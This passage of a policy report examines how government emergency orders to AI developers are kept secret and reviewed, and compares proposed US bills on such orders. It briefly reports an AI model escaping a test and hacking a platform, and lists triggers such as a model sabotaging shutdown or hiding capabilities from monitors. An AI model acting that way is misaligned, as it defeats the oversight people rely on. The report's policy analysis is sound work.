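2. The agent reviews each letter separately and writes down why the gag should continue or end.
3. A supervisor, an FBI lawyer and a more senior supervisor review those reasons.
4. A senior official, usually the head of the field office, makes the decision. The whole review must finish within 30 days of the alert.
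5. If the official decides to end the gag, headquarters checks that decision for consistency with others, and the FBI then notifies the company.

Under the rules, a gag ends unless the FBI finds a reason to keep it, but in practice the FBI lifted few of the gags it reviewed. EFF sued for the records and found that the FBI had reviewed 11,874 gags between February 2016 and September 2017 and lifted 760 of them, or 6.4%. EFF represented two companies fighting such gags, but the figures come from the FBI. They are also old, and conditions may have changed since.

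The review procedures partly explain the result. The people reviewing a gag hold the same jobs as those who approved it, and they may reuse the original reasons if those still apply. Lifting a gag requires an extra check, but keeping it doesn't. If the FBI keeps a gag when the investigation closes, the procedures don't require another review. They also don't cover investigations that closed before the procedures took effect.

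Companies can still ask a court to intervene, but the court might not set an end date either. In *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order requiring a company to keep quiet about three letters "unless and until the Government informs it otherwise".

Under the FBI's timetable, Anthropic might have had to wait until 2029 to explain why its models became unavailable in June. A gag on an AI order should end with the order, unless an official from another agency identifies a specific harm that disclosure would still cause. Developers would also need a duty to notify customers, because they might not do so when merely permitted to. EFF found that most companies published nothing after the FBI released them from a gag.

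### When the government's records become public

President Obama's 2009 order on classification still governs most secret records. President Trump had not replaced it by August 17, 2026, when the National Archives office that oversees classification issued new appeal procedures under it (ISOO, 2026).

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official who classifies information must choose a date or event for its release. If the official can't identify an earlier one, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. For an order about an encryption library, the event could be the day most users have installed the repaired version. That would protect users for as long as necessary without keeping the record secret for another decade.

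Classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at the end of the year in which they become 25 years old (White House, 2010). Exceptions cover subjects such as human sources and weapons of mass destruction. Because of the long wait, automatic declassification helps historians but few of the people affected by the order.

Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, to avoid embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The last prohibition could matter if an order favoured one developer over another, but somebody has to see the document to know that officials broke the rule.

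These limits also apply only to classified records. The June letter had no known classification, so it had no declassification date. The test results behind a future order may well be classified, however, because the White House's June 2026 order on AI puts the government's cyber tests in a classified process.

### Asking for release sooner

Any US citizen, permanent resident or American organisation can ask an agency to review a classified document for release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. The request must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. If the agency refuses and rejects an internal appeal, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). The requester can also appeal to the panel if the agency takes more than a year to decide the request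 or more than 180 days to decide the internal appeal.

The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the White House's national security staff. They decide by majority vote, so an agency can't keep its own secret classified without other members' votes. Only the president can overturn their rulings. The table's long-run figures come from Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), the 2018 and 2019 figures from an ISCAP presentation (2019), and the latest from ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

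| Fiscal years | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret | Share at least partly released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2015 | Over 2,400 | 694 | About 1,100 | About 600 | About 75% |
| 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 77% |
| 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 53% |
| 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 79% |

People appeal when they think they can win, so these rates don't show that agencies wrongly classify three-quarters of their secrets. Many of the documents are also decades old and may no longer be sensitive. But agencies had refused to release them, and colleagues from other agencies who read the same pages often disagreed with those refusals.

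The panel's main weakness is that it is slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, and about 1,200 were still pending in 2024. That year it decided 14 appeals, closed 44 for administrative reasons and received 34 new ones. At those rates, clearing the backlog would take about 50 years. Two of the appeals it decided in 2024 dated from 2014 and 2015.

More than half of the cases reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under the August 2026 procedures, the panel can send such a case back and give the agency another year. Someone who asked to see an AI order the day after officials issued it could therefore wait more than two years for a first answer.

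The 2009 order encourages people who lawfully hold classified information, including a developer's cleared employees, to challenge its classification, and protects them from retribution. They can appeal to the panel if the agency doesn't answer within 120 days, according to the rules on CustomsMobile, but not while a court is considering the same information. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided one such challenge, from somebody at the NSA. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which passages were classified.

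Under the Freedom of Information Act, people who are refused records can sue. A judge can examine the documents privately and order their release, but the act exempts properly classified information, and judges usually defer to officials on what qualifies. Agencies can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. EFF's suit over the gags shows that the act can work, but slowly. EFF filed its request in September 2016, and the FBI replied that it had no such records. EFF sued and won in 2019. Along the way, the FBI tried to withhold the names of companies even though it had just told those companies they were free to identify themselves.

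A file on an AI order might contain papers from Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA, and each agency may want to conduct its own review before release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* attributes decades of delay in historical releases to referring records between agencies for review, and proposes letting the National Archives declassify other agencies' old records. For a recent order, giving one official authority over the whole file would help more.

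### Publishing legal interpretations

Since 2015, the Director of National Intelligence has had to review Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinions that contain a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of them as practicable. The text on PolicyRisk allows redactions. If even a redacted opinion would be too dangerous to release, the government can instead publish the Attorney General's summary of the court's interpretation.

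More than a year after the law passed, the government had not used it to release any opinion from before June 2015, according to Clearinghouse's description of EFF's lawsuit. The records of Yahoo's challenge, decided in 2008, had also taken years to come out. Congress added a 180-day limit in 2024, but it runs from the start of the review rather than the court's decision, so officials can still delay by starting the review late.

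The idea would suit AI orders because an attacker can seldom learn anything from a legal interpretation. The Commerce Department could have explained in June, without describing the jailbreak, why it thought using a model counted as an export. A summary due within a fixed time after the order would have let lawyers dispute that interpretation even if nobody had leaked the letter.

Congress and the president can move faster than any of these procedures. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose a secret, and if the president objects within five days, the full Senate decides. Lawmakers can also ask the Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body, to recommend that the president release particular records. The board was handling requests from both chambers in 2026.

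The president can declassify executive-branch records at will. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the president gave his acting intelligence director that freedom in July, and that a former official warned careless releases could expose hacking tools. Officials with such freedom could also publish the one test that supports an AI order and keep the others secret, so a partial release should at least list what it leaves out.

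### Two reviews that led to change

In January 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies, after the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. Over 16 months it interviewed about 800 people and collected some 110,000 documents. It had subpoena power but still had to bargain with the White House over access.

One of its discoveries closely resembles the reported pause in AI cryptography research. For 30 years from 1945, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of most international telegrams. They did so at officials' request, without a court order, after receiving verbal assurances that the government would not prosecute them. Church made the arrangement public over the Ford administration's objections.

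The committee's work led to permanent intelligence committees in both chambers and to the 1978 law that created the FISC. But the Justice Department prosecuted nobody over the telegrams, and the customers received no compensation.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report on the telephone records programme came from a smaller, faster review, which began after Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 and took about seven months. The board examined the secret details of 12 terrorism cases in which officials said the programme had helped, and it also heard critics in public. It found that the programme had identified a previously unknown suspect in one of the cases. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

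The board split 3–2 on whether the programme was lawful, but its finding about the 12 cases made the programme harder to defend. The report was only one reason Congress ended the programme. An appeals court had also ruled against the programme in May 2015, a few weeks before Congress acted.

Both reviews began with a leak, which is an unreliable way to start one. They worked because reviewers could compare officials' claims with the original files. An AI order should trigger a review automatically when it ends, and the original files must still exist for reviewers to check.

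### What to keep for a fair review

For a review of an order to an AI developer, the company and the government would need to preserve:

- **The written reasons.** These should include the signed order, earlier drafts, legal advice, and notes of calls made the same day. Any different reasons given to the company, Congress or reporters belong in the file too.
- **The evidence officials saw.** Reviewers need the original report with the time it arrived, who sent it and what interest the sender had. A summary written afterwards is a poor substitute.
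- **The model's weights.** A cryptographic fingerprint taken on the day of the order would let reviewers confirm that nobody had changed them.
- **The safeguards in use that day.** Filters, standing instructions, routing rules and connected tools can matter as much as the weights.
- **Logs.** Records of relevant requests could show whether anybody had actually misused the model. The company should keep only what the review needs, since customers' conversations are private.
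- **All test results.** Failed attacks count as much as successful ones, as do the results for other models.

A far graver case, from the Second World War, shows why drafts matter. In a report defending the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, General John DeWitt first wrote that the army could not have separated loyal people from disloyal ones, however much time it had. The War Department changed this to say that there had been no time, and ordered the original copies destroyed. A researcher found a surviving copy in the National Archives in 1982. The next year, it helped Fred Korematsu get his conviction for refusing to leave his home overturned.

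Some proposed laws would require developers to preserve model weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. That promise doesn't cover old filters, which are easier to lose because companies change them often.

### Testing the model again

Reviewers of an AI order can load the preserved model and repeat the attack that worried officials, whereas reviewers of a surveillance order can't find out what would have happened without it. If Anthropic kept Fable and its safeguards as they were on June 12, an independent team could still settle much of the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak by running the test that thezvi proposed, using old copies of the affected software.

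One attempt is not enough to test an attack, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Suppose an attack works once in 20 attempts on average. Ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, and testers would need 59 for a 95% chance of seeing it work. If an attack fails 300 times in a row, testers can be fairly confident that its success rate is below 1%. The original researchers should therefore record how many attempts they made, not only the one that worked.

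Stored weights are a security risk because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards, which might be worse than the danger that prompted the order. The company could keep one encrypted copy offline and give an independent body part of the key, so that neither could decrypt it alone. The government would not need a copy, and a company in a dispute with officials would have good reason not to hand one over.

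Testers must also use the safeguards Fable had when officials saw it. Anthropic's later filter nearly always blocks Amazon's technique, so testing the current version would reveal very little about the earlier one. If officials stopped a research project, the best evidence may be whether another laboratory later made the same discovery.

Hindsight can distort a review in either direction. Later testers may know better techniques and get more out of the old model than anyone could have in June, which would make the order look wiser than it was. If they find no danger, reviewers may blame officials who had a credible warning and three hours to act on it. To reduce this distortion, reviewers could first judge whether the order was reasonable using only what officials had at the time, and see the new test results afterwards. The remedy should depend on whether the order was unreasonable when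 it was issued or was reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

### Remedies for an unjustified order

American companies have little right to compensation when the government stops their business in an emergency. In 1942, officials ordered gold mines to close so that the miners would move to mines producing metals needed for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines or used them. By contrast, when officials took over a coal mine to prevent a strike, the Court made the government pay for the resulting losses in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951). An order to switch off a model looks more like the order to close the gold mines.

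A developer's customers would probably have a weaker claim to compensation than the developer. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War, and a buyer lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A small firm like Legion LegalTech would face the same objection, so Congress would have to create a right to payment.

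Officials might hesitate to order a necessary halt if every mistake cost the government billions, but without having to pay for any mistakes, the government has less reason to narrow an order or end it promptly. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to compensate direct losses when officials misstated the evidence or kept an order in force after learning it was wrong, but not when they made an honest mistake in the first few days.

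Correcting the record is cheaper and may matter more to a company accused of recklessness. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford doctoral student, on the No Fly List by filling in a form incorrectly. The government fought her lawsuit for eight years until, in 2014, a judge ordered it to correct its records. For an AI order, the correction should go to everyone who heard the original claim, including allied governments and customers. If the order was justified, that finding should be published just as clearly.

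Discipline depends on separating bad judgment from dishonesty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*, an inspector general found that FBI agents had broken the rules for using national security letters but had committed no crimes. Retraining and closer supervision are sensible responses to that kind of failure. The misconduct was worse in the Carter Page case, where a review found that an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, had altered an email that a colleague relied on for one of the surveillance applications. He pleaded guilty in 2020 and received probation. Investigators could prove the change because they had the original email.

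## Proposed laws for emergency orders to AI developers

The law behind the June order did not require officials to give it an end date, report it promptly to Congress or explain it to the people who lost access. Two House bills would create a power for such emergencies and attach some of those duties to it. Anthropic has drafted a proposal for a narrower power, and outside analysts have proposed safeguards that could be added to any of these proposals. None had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January must be reintroduced.

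### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on July 23. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), mentioned that an OpenAI model had recently escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that the Commerce Department had recently had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

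The bill gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. An order also requires a "covered incident" that has already happened. The text before the US House of Representatives lists four kinds:

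- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

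The definitions exclude anything that happens during structured testing. They therefore fit neither event in the announcement very well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The June order fits even less well. Amazon's researchers had shown what Fable would do with flawed software, but as far as the public knows, the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused any damage. If the bill had been law in June, the government would probably still have used export controls.

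Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, made the opposite complaint, that the government could shut AI down on a whim. The definition of a loss of control gives this some support, because it does not require anyone to be harmed. A model that disobeys an instruction in a "high-stakes context" might qualify, even though models do this in situations that nobody calls an emergency. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", but the secretary decides what is proportionate.

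The bill applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill would not cover a model in its first year on the market, because it earned nothing the year before. Under that reading, the bill would not have covered Fable in June. Officials could probably fix this, since the bill lets them update its definitions by rule.

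An order can require the company to stop running a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the model down. Disabling a capability appears only in a separate list of milder steps, not in the clause on orders. But the clause's list isn't exhaustive, and suspending every request about code-breaking as a "use pattern" would have much the same effect as disabling that capability.

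Once an order arrives, the company must do three things as soon as practicable: preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records the running system produces); tell each operator and user, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them; and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. Officials must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. The duty to preserve evidence is useful but incomplete, because it doesn't mention the filters and standing instructions that reviewers would need to repeat a test.

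The duty to tell users about an order is the bill's best protection against secrecy. Because this duty is in the subsection on emergency orders, a company that obeyed an order but hid it from users could be fined up to $20 million a day for each violation, after notice and a hearing. The maximum for violating the rest of the bill is $2 million a day. The bill makes no exception for classified orders, so a company that received one might have to choose between a fine for hiding it and prosecution for disclosing it. Congress would need to resolve that conflict before passing the bill.

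The bill places lighter duties on officials. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the decision, the actions ordered and the company's name, but the bill doesn't set a deadline or specify which committee should receive the report. It also doesn't require the secretary to give the company written reasons.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the silence counts as a refusal. If the bill had applied to the June letter, Anthropic would have had to file by 5:21 on Sunday afternoon and might have been refused by the following Friday without learning why.

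The company could also have gone to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the letter, by August 11, but the court would have had no deadline to rule. Still, the company would be better off than under export law. The bill contains no exemption from ordinary court review, so the judges could consider whether the evidence supported the order. Only a company under an order can use this route, so customers like Legion LegalTech could not.

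The bill also exempts the nonpublic information in companies' submissions from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. This protects trade secrets and perhaps encourages candour, but it would hide the company's account of the incident. The exemption does not cover the order or the officials' analysis, so a journalist could request those, subject to the usual exceptions for classified material.

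The bill's largest omission is an end date for orders. An order lasts until the secretary withdraws it or a court cancels it, and the bill has no criteria for lifting it. Officials never have to publish an order. Three short additions would fix much of this: a deadline for the report, an expiry date that officials could extend only with fresh reasons, and publication once the danger has passed.

No amendment had appeared by late November, when Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he will have more influence over the agenda if he has to reintroduce the bill in January.

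### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a much larger bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which they published in June as a discussion draft for comment. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft is 269 pages long, with titles on frontier AI, workers, cybersecurity and research, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, Michelle De Mooy (2026) describes the draft's approach to frontier models as transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing.

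According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the sponsors then turned one part of the draft into a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed procedure anyone has proposed for emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An order would work as follows:

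1. The secretary issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The order names the model, describes the danger, lists the restrictions and states what would end them.
3. Within three days, four congressional committees receive a copy and the reasons for it, in unclassified form as far as possible.
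4. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, must show the company all the information behind the order, and bears the burden of justifying it.
5. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
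6. The secretary publishes the final order, with redactions if necessary and an explanation of what kind of material is missing.

This proposal would address many of the complaints about what happened in June, because Anthropic would have received the evidence, the reasons and a list of what it had to do. But the hearing clause makes no exception for classified evidence. The government would probably not accept that, since it refused to show its evidence to a cleared lawyer in the Twitter case. If Congress adds an exception, the right to see the evidence may be of little use in the cases where secrecy matters most.

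The bill is weakest on short orders. No court can review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law is unconstitutional. The duty to publish also begins only with the final order. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the secretary could have imposed and lifted them as a provisional order without court review or publication. Officials can't repeat a provisional order unless the facts are materially different. But they could lift a mistaken order on day 44 and never have to defend it in court. They would have to defend it only at the department's own hearing, and only if the company had asked for one. Congress could fix this by requiring every order to be published when it ends and letting courts review orders that have lapsed.

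The bill also does not require companies to tell users. It has no gag provision, so Anthropic would have been free to tell them, but a company could choose not to.

The other notable clause makes this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, can limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any action that bypassed the procedure. The clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of restricting a model, which might include a firm request by telephone. However, officials could avoid the clause by giving another reason for the restriction. The June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a court would have to decide whether that amounted to the same risk.

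The definition of catastrophic risk might also have weakened Anthropic's main argument in June. The definition excludes information only if people could get it from "a source other than a foundation model", so evidence that eight other AI models could write the same exploit would not count. The rule makes some sense, since otherwise every developer could defend itself by pointing to its rivals' models, but it would also allow officials to single out one company for an ability that all its rivals also sell.

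Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new disclosure duties on developers, which could have affected laws like California's SB 53. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but no revised text had appeared by late November.

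Other proposals would do less to address emergency orders. De Mooy describes an AI Incident Reporting Act under which the Commerce Department would notify congressional leaders and committees after a company reports a serious incident. Congress would learn about the danger but not necessarily about what officials told the company to do. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune are preparing a bill on catastrophic risks, which Semafor considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats, so the bill may not cover code-breaking. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft before the public could read it.

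### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's proposals

In June 2026 Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous models, under rules "carefully designed to prevent government overreach". Its lobbyists later gave some congressional offices a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October.

*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a draft bill under which the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test frontier models and report any such risk within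 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

Under the draft bill, the department could not issue an order itself but would have to persuade a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Had the bill been law in June, the department would have had to argue that a jailbreak Anthropic described as minor threatened a billion dollars in damage, and on the public evidence it would probably have lost. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this design. That doesn't make the design wrong, since the company had also just experienced an order issued without a judge's approval.

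*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The second criticism is right if the court procedure would replace export letters, which officials can send in an afternoon. But making models harder to stop may not be a defect if the government would often stop the wrong one. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) argues that the most important details are the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply to the court. A judge who takes "imminent" to mean that an attack is already under way would almost never act in time.

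Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill, but not this part. The company conceded that its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, in part because ideas about pacing AI development were too new to put into legislative language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that lobbyists who circulate a bill are showing Congress what they would accept, and that offering these terms was a bad sign.

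Dario Amodei proposed further measures at the end of November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals are not statutory text. They increase the need for publication rules because outsiders can't see when officials have stopped a training run. Evaluators inside the laboratory would know, and could report it if the law protected them.

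### Safeguards from outside analysts

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) asks Congress to make such restrictions subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, "regardless of the authority used". Safeguards that applied only to a new AI law would do little if officials could keep using export letters without them. In the article's example of what secrecy could hide, officials approve the Republican National Committee for early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee.

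Congress would find it hard to override an emergency order. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, it has generally been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress could avoid this problem by making long-lasting orders expire unless both chambers approve them.

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote mainly about the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release, but most of her safeguards would also work for emergency orders. She wants officials to give the developer a written explanation of any restriction, a specified way to get it lifted and an appeal to a different government authority. Reviews would have a time limit, after which the company could release the model unless officials invoked a defined legal power. The public would get yearly statistics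 and prompt notice of any restriction.

She would keep technical findings secret where necessary, but make public a restriction's existence, duration and outcome. Export law offers a precedent, since the government has long published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that trigger controls while keeping its own assessments classified. Her rule works for orders to halt, but when an order limits capabilities, officials may need to withhold the developer's name for a while.

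De Mooy also asks what happens if officials don't report, which neither House bill addresses. She suggests a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress. If the failures continued, the power would end automatically until Congress renewed it.

The table compares the proposals that include a power to restrict a model or safeguards for such a power. "Not reported" means that press accounts of Anthropic's draft do not describe the point.

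| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Center for American Progress | De Mooy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has happened | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk from three listed causes | Left to Congress | Published capability thresholds |
| Decider | Homeland Security | Commerce | Judge, at Commerce's request | President, temporarily | Officials with a defined legal power |
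| Reasons | To Congress | To the company and Congress | To the judge | Mandatory disclosure | To the company, in writing |
| Court | Appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | Trial court, only after a final order | Before any block | Yes | Appeal to another authority |
| Legislature | Report with no deadline | Copy within three days | Not reported | Possible override | Unclassified summaries |
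| Public notice | Company tells users | None for provisional orders | Not reported | Mandatory disclosure | Prompt |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then renewable 90-day terms | Not reported | Temporary, length open | Maximum period, then release |
| Later publication | None | Final orders, renewals and withdrawals | Not reported | Left to Congress | Yearly statistics |
| Remedy | Reconsideration or court; no compensation | Officials must lift the order when the danger ends; no compensation | Judge can refuse | Access to courts | Appeal and a defined way out |

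### A secret 60-day order under existing law and three proposals

Suppose a model already on sale becomes able to find weaknesses in an encryption algorithm that banks use. The NSA wants the developer to disable the model's code-breaking ability for 60 days while the banks replace the algorithm, and it wants as few people as possible to know.

Under existing export law, the NSA would go to the Commerce Department, which could send the developer an is-informed letter the same day, requiring a licence for foreign access. The letter could not directly order the company to remove an ability, so officials would offer to drop or narrow it if the company blocked code-breaking for everybody. A few people at the two agencies would know about the arrangement, along with the company's executives and the engineers who changed the filter, but nobody would have to tell any other department.

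The company could object by telephone. It could also sue, but mainly by arguing that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Export law would not stop it from telling customers about the letter unless officials classified it. If the company agreed to stay quiet, the banks would see only that the model had become less helpful, and Congress might get one sentence about the restriction in an annual report. The 60-day limit would be only a promise, because the law would not end the restriction on day 60 or require anyone to check whether the banks had finished.

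Under the Kill Switch Act, a model that finds weaknesses when a user asks it to has not caused a covered incident. Officials could proceed only if something else had happened, such as the model concealing its ability from a monitoring system. The Homeland Security Secretary would then consult the Commerce Secretary and the intelligence director, so at least three departments would know about the order before it went out.

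The developer would then have to tell its users. Within days, banks, other developers and journalists would learn that the government had restricted code-breaking, though not which algorithm was weak. Attackers would learn this too, so the order would no longer be secret in the way the NSA wanted. The developer could petition on day 2 and would have an answer by day 7, with no reply counting as a refusal. It could file in court until day 60, when the order was due to end. Users would know about the order, but the bill would give them no right to challenge it. Congress might not get the report until the restriction was over.

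Under Anthropic's draft, the process might start with an outside evaluator, who would have 72 hours to report the danger to the Commerce Department. The evaluator's staff, some officials, the company and a judge would know before anything happened to the model. The company could dispute the evidence at that stage, a right that neither export law nor the Kill Switch Act guarantees. A working attack on bank encryption could easily cost more than $1 billion, so the dispute would be over whether the danger was imminent. If the judge found that it was, the court would presumably set the terms, including the 60 days. Customers would probably know nothing if the judge sealed the case, and they would have nobody in court to explain that banks also use the model to find their own weaknesses.

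The FRONTIER Act would let officials keep an order completely secret from the public for at most 45 days. Four committees would have the order by day 3, and the company could have a decision from its hearing by day 40. For the restriction to last until day 60, the secretary would have to issue a final order. The department must publish that order but could leave out the algorithm. By then the banks would have had six weeks to start replacing the algorithm, so that seems a sensible time to tell everyone else that the restriction exists.

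### Delay and routine use

The two House bills both let an order take effect before any hearing, report or appeal, and require only consultation or a short written explanation beforehand. Officials may still object that safeguards would slow them down when hours matter, but this objection is not very persuasive against these bills. In June, almost a day passed between Amazon's call and the Commerce Department's letter, and officials spent much of that time on the phone with Anthropic.

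The objection is much stronger against a rule that a judge must approve an order before it takes effect. A judge might take days to understand the evidence while people were using the model to attack hospitals. Congress could borrow the emergency rule for foreign-intelligence surveillance, which lets officials act first and apply to the court within seven days. Anthropic's draft would then keep its best feature, a judge who hears both sides, without making the government wait for a ruling. However, a mistaken order could do damage for a week before a judge saw it.

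Safeguards can also tempt officials to avoid the formal procedure, for example by telephoning a company instead of signing a finding. A law should therefore require a written record of any request to halt or restrict a model, with a copy to Congress. Some officials would still break this rule, but the company would have a reason to insist on a record, because it would protect the company if customers or investors later asked why it had complied.

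People who fear government power object instead that a statute for emergency orders would make them routine. Experience with older powers supports this objection. The FBI used national security letters on a large scale after Congress loosened the rules, and thousands of invention secrecy orders remain in force. A power with its own office and standard forms is easier to use than one that lawyers have to improvise, and officials who have it will be blamed if they don't use it.

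Without a new statute, the government would keep using export letters and private requests, as it did several times in 2026, so each bill is better compared with those methods. The FRONTIER Act would probably reduce secret restrictions on models, because it closes off some other ways of imposing them and makes officials justify each renewal. The Kill Switch Act is harder to judge. Its duty to tell users would discourage secret orders, but orders without an end date tend to accumulate, and the act's loose definition of a loss of control could allow many of them.

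Congress could limit the risk by giving the power an expiry date, which neither House bill does. Officials would then have to return to Congress every few years with a list of the orders they had issued and what became of each. The drawback is that the power could lapse if Congress doesn't renew it on time, as most Defense Production Act powers did in late 2025. A law on AI orders could let existing restrictions run to their own end dates, so that a lapse would stop new orders without suddenly lifting restrictions on a dangerous model.
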